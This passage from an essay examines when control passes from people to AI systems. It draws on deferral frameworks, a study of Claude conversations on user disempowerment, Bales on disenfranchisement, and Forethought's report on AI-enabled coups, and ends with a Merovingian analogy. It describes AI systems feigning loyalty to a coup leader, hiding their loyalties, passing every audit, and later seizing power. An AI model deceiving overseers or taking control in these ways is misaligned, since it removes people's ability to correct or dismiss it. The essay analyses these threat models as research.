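Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* offers a way to describe the transfer of control without picking a single moment when it happens. It treats people's ability to withstand AI systems that turned against them, and their reliance on those systems, as matters of degree that can vary from task to task. The freight owner could go through her company this way and find that she relies on the system completely for both pricing, where it could do limited harm, and leases, where it could ruin her. That would be more useful to her than a date for the transfer. Some of these changes are sudden, however. Whether Gale's system holds the only keys is not a matter of degree, and she could hand them over in an afternoon.

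The same critic asked why trust in AI systems should count as a handoff when trust in people doesn't. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them. Workers as a class could presumably dispossess shareholders as a class. Yet nobody says shareholders have "handed off trust". Kokotajlo liked the analogy, admitted to being somewhat dissatisfied with the proposal because of it, and asked for better terms. The critic suggested describing how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether power lies with one AI system or many competing ones.

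The last of these suggestions explains much of the difference between the cases. Suppose that ruining a company takes ten people, and that each independently has a 5% chance of being willing. The chance that all ten are willing is about one in ten trillion. If ten copies of one AI system do the same jobs and always decide alike, the chance is 5%. Real employees do influence one another, so the first figure is far too low, but they would still have to organise a conspiracy, and someone usually reveals it. Shareholders can safely be inattentive because their employees disagree with one another. The analogy is therefore a good argument against the word "trust", but it gives little reason to treat a workforce of copies as no more dangerous than a workforce of people.

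Another reader proposed a third category, *epistemic handoff*. If a president makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings from Agent-4, that begins to look like a disguised decision handoff. Kokotajlo's definition covers a president who simply does what the system recommends. It doesn't clearly cover one who weighs the briefings, argues with the staff and then makes a decision that the briefings had made nearly certain. Agent-4 strongly influences what changes this president's mind, but by the test about wishes the president may still look fully in control, since any change of mind would change the policy.

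Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes a similar worry in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He imagines a president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations but can't fully understand them. Following them might be right each time, he says, yet society would have moved much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand, without anyone acting maliciously. He compares this to chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person who chose among a computer's suggestions could still beat the computer alone, until computers became so good that the person only made the play worse. (Altman remembers this taking two or three months, but teams of people and computers were still winning tournaments in 2005.) If AI reached that point in government, a president who insisted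 on choosing would keep control of the decision but get a worse result.

Private users already hand over some decisions to AI just by asking it for advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 or 100 exchanges, and seem to have sent them almost unchanged. A few came back with regrets, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring phrase among them.

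Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind than to the average conversation. The researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards, and they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. Even so, the ratings suggest that an owner's satisfaction is not a reliable sign that she is still in charge.

### People who still get what they want

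In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. *Incapacitation* is losing the power to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If AI systems came to make those decisions, people could be disenfranchised and still live well.

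A trust handoff resembles domination. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a master can dominate someone without ever giving an order, because being able to give one is enough. Power over others can also be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Gale agreed to her system's position and benefits from it, so she might compare it to the coach. But unlike the players, who can leave the team, she can't take back control.

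People can be disenfranchised without suffering hardship. Bales imagines that people keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. People might flourish, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened from then on, so Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised. He grants that some would not call this disempowerment, and he thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from whether the situation is bad.

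Chin and colleagues' definition of control gives a good argument to the people who refuse, because it doesn't require control over the AI systems themselves. If people on Bales's Earth can set goals for their cities, families and climate and reliably reach them, they control those things. They would have lost control of the galaxy only if they had once had some prospect of controlling it.

If people achieve their goals because they have weapons that the AI systems fear, as in one version of Bales's example, their success rests partly on their own power. If they succeed only because the systems happen to be kind, everything they reliably achieve depends on that kindness lasting. Such dependence doesn't necessarily rule out control. A taxi passenger also depends on a driver's goodwill, and we don't usually say that the passenger lacks control of where the journey ends. But the passenger has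 good evidence about drivers, and can complain to the company or get out at the next light. People on such an Earth would be both in control in Chin and colleagues' sense and dominated in Pettit's.

The contrary view gives the freight owner no comfort about her old routes, because she probably couldn't get them back if she wanted them.

Bales doubts that AI systems would take over the shaping of civilisation unless they had "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales. Controlling the rest of the world might help a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, but not one that only has to advise on one trade in the next minute. He considers the arguments that AI systems will have such broad goals speculative. But "Make the company grow" is as open-ended as the money-making goal, and the owner typed it without a thought.

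An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing decisions to AI systems that are good at moral reflection. It answers the worry that this would disenfranchise people by claiming that our current course, without a handoff, would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That may be a reason to give up control, but it doesn't show that people would keep it.

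A handoff might also be temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that AI systems could return decisions to people, perhaps because they had finished a limited task or could not make themselves trustworthy at the next level of ability. It therefore advises people not to dismantle their institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that the institutions might survive in name only, because AI systems tend to take over the hardest decisions first, and people learned judgment by making those decisions. For example, a committee's reviews may still sound competent long after its members have lost the ability to do the work themselves.

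### A ruler who depends on AI systems

The principals discussed so far have been content with their position or unaware of it. A ruler who uses AI systems to seize a country is more ambitious, but he may end up with less control than any of those principals.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A leader also has to justify his actions in terms his supporters can accept, which limits what he can openly do.

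If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace his soldiers, then his officials and workers, and eventually even his closest allies. Each replacement would remove someone who could limit his power by saying no, but would also make him more dependent on the systems. By the end he would rely on them to fight, to govern and to keep him informed about the country. If they refused an order, he would have nobody to send against them.

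A leader who uses AI systems to seize power also can't easily have people check on them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the report, points out that most people would oppose such a leader's plans, so he can't use people to keep the systems in line while the systems seize power for him. An elected government that distrusted its systems could call on thousands of independent experts, but he has to trust his systems when they are best placed to betray him. Forethought warns that a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal might succeed for a while, until the systems take power for themselves.

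### A human takeover or an AI takeover

The participants in that discussion disagreed about what to call such a coup. The argument began with a claim that preventing coups might be a mistake. Suppose that a takeover by a person costs 10% of the value of the future and a takeover by AI systems costs all of it. If a human takeover also prevents an AI takeover, one participant reasoned, then making it more likely is good as long as the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. (The 10% is an assumption, and a generous one to dictators. Forethought fears that such a coup could lead to atrocities and to rule without end.)

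One participant replied that a successful coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. If the AI systems could have kept power but gave it to the coup's leader, that suggests they were loyal, and loyal systems wouldn't have taken over themselves. Another participant thought this was weak evidence of loyalty. Disloyal systems might give the leader power because he was still useful to them, and keep using him while they gained more power.

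Some cases fall between a human takeover and an AI takeover. Suppose a leader takes power and believes he is in charge, but his AI systems will almost certainly take control eventually. They keep him only because a human head of state is useful in international politics. One could call this an AI takeover, because that is the likely outcome, or a temporary human takeover.

An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters. In it, 100 coups succeed, and in 30 of them the AI systems later displace the leader. A future with no takeover scores 1, a lasting human takeover scores 0.9 and an AI takeover scores 0.

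| How one classifies the 30 | Human takeovers | Of these, later lost to AI systems | AI systems in power at the end | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeovers from the start | 70 | 0% | 30 | 63 |
| Human takeovers that didn't last | 100 | 30% | 30 | 63 |

The classification changes whether AI takeover counts as a serious risk after a human takeover. As the participant who raised the question noted, it doesn't change how many countries the AI systems end up ruling or what the futures are worth. Mixing the two classifications, however, gives the wrong total. Someone who counts 100 human takeovers, as in the second row, and assumes that none of them leads to an AI takeover, as in the first, gets 90. If AI systems would have taken power in 30 of the 100 cases without any coup, the alternative was worth 70, so the coups seem to have done a lot of good. Counted consistently, the coups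 are worth 63, which is less than 70, so they did harm.

The original argument makes this mistake unless coups prevent AI takeovers. With these figures, coups would have to reduce the number of AI takeovers from 30 to about 22 before they did any good. They might do so if a coup ended a reckless race between companies, or if the leader's country was far enough ahead to end the international race too. But coups might also increase the number of AI takeovers. One participant expects someone who wants to seize power to train AI systems in the skills a disloyal system would need to displace him: hiding their real loyalties from everyone else, passing every audit, and carrying out plans that he doesn't fully understand.

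The answer matters more to people who have to deal with this leader. A foreign government that takes him for the ruler will negotiate with him, threaten him or try to outlast him. But if his systems will decide in the end, his promises will hold only if the systems are willing to keep them, and a resistance movement that removes him will leave the systems in control. The tests from the freight company have different results at different times. His wishes may be the best predictor of this year's taxes and arrests, but his systems' aims are a better predictor of who will rule in twenty years. He can still change a tax if he changes his mind, but the systems will stay even if he decides to dismantle them.

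A dictator who rules through AI systems controls a good deal as long as they carry out his orders, but they can end his control by refusing. Bales would not yet call humanity disenfranchised, because he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. Humanity would become disenfranchised once the systems stopped carrying out those whims, and outsiders might not see any change.

### Pippin and the last Merovingian

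The Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, had kings from the Merovingian family. But by the early eighth century the real ruler was the king's servant, an official called the mayor of the palace. In 751 the mayor, Pippin, sent King Childeric III to a monastery and became king himself.

Einhard, who served Pippin's son Charlemagne, wrote that the last Merovingian kings had little beyond the title. In his account, the king sat on his throne with his long hair and beard and gave foreign ambassadors the answers he had been taught, or even ordered, to give. Einhard was writing for the family that had replaced the Merovingians and had every reason to make them look useless, but there is other strong evidence that decisions had passed to the mayor. When an earlier king died in 737, Pippin's father, Charles Martel, left the throne empty and ruled until his own death four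 years later.

The mayors had not always been able to take the throne. About a century before Pippin, his great-grandmother's brother Grimoald, also a mayor, made his own son king, but the attempt ended with Grimoald's execution. Before he tried, people at court might well have disagreed about whether a mayor could succeed, and if he had waited, they would not have found out.

In 743, Pippin and his brother put Childeric on the empty throne, probably because they faced revolts and a Merovingian king made their rule look lawful. Childeric was useful to them in much the way the coup leader is useful to his AI systems. Eight years later, Pippin no longer needed him. According to the Frankish royal annals, Pippin sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary, before deposing Childeric, whether it was good that the Franks had kings without royal power. Zachary answered that it was better to give the title of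 king to the man who had the power.

By the pope's standard, the takeover was complete decades before Childeric was deposed and tonsured in 751. The coup leader is a harder case because people, or at least his AI systems, carry out his orders, whereas Childeric seems to have given none that mattered. Childeric also presumably knew he had little power. Pippin still had to win over the nobles, the bishops and the pope before he could take the crown, so other people had several chances to stop him. AI systems that had already replaced a country's soldiers and officials would have far fewer people to persuade.

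If control passes when a ruler can no longer dismiss his servants, the Merovingian kings lost it over several reigns. A leader who seizes a country with AI systems instead of soldiers may lose the ability to dismiss those systems on the day he takes power.
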